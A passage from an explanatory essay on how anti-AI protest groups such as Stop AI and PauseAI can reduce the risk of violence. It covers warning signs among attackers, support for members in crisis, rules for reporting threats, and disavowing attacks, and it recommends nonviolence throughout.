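Supporters of organised protest can argue that some anti-abortion activists became violent after losing blockades as a peaceful outlet. Since the blockades were illegal, this argument supports Stop AI more than PauseAI. But Weiss-Blatt could cite the same history, because the anti-abortion movement's peaceful leaders had spent years calling doctors murderers. The order of events fits both explanations, and most activists who gave up blockades did not attack anyone.

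Friends and relatives of people who plan terrorist attacks often have some warning. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned such attacks, mostly alone. In about 64% of cases, the person had told family or friends that they intended to do something of the kind. About a third had a history of mental illness. The study covered only people who went on to plan or carry out attacks, so it doesn't show that most people who talk about violence will commit it.

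### Helping members in distress

Expelling a member in crisis to enforce nonviolence protects the group's reputation and its other members, but it also separates the person from those most likely to notice them getting worse. Stop AI was right to keep Kirchner away from its money and to keep talking to him, but it could have done more to make one friend outside the dispute responsible for staying in touch and helping him find professional care.

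Some activists are especially vulnerable because they have given up so much for the campaign. According to KQED, Kirchner moved from Seattle to found Stop AI, and Guido Reichstadter left his two teenage children in Miami to join. Someone whose friends, housemates and purpose come from one small group may lose them all in a single argument. Groups can reduce this risk by encouraging members to keep jobs and outside friendships, and by letting people step back without treating them as traitors.

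Members also need to agree beforehand on when to call the police, so that no one has to decide under pressure whether to report a friend. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that therapists whose patients pose a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Volunteers have no such legal duty, but a group could adopt a similar rule. Members could then talk about despair or anger in confidence, knowing that a serious threat against someone would lead to a warning.

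A group's message to the missing person also matters. Stop AI ended its statement about Kirchner by telling him that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not yet done anything irreversible, which gave him a reason to stop. The group then added, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found this slogan inappropriate on a day when hundreds of OpenAI employees feared being hurt. The commenter was right about the slogan, but the appeal to Kirchner was worth making publicly because nobody knew how else to reach him.

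### People who never joined

The man accused of attacking Altman's home was never a member of PauseAI, which answers the charge that the group directed or helped him. Its warnings may still have influenced him, since people can encounter such warnings in interviews or in a book such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without ever speaking to an activist. Transformer notes that as a movement's appeal broadens, it inevitably loses control over what individuals will do for its cause.

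Disavowing an attack comes too late to protect the victim, but it is still worthwhile. It shows other supporters that they will win no admiration by copying the attack, and it may help the public distinguish peaceful groups from violent individuals.

Leaders have more influence over strangers through what they say before an attack. They can't vet everyone who watches an interview, but they can use it to admit uncertainty about the danger, reject violence and suggest something lawful that a frightened viewer could do that week.
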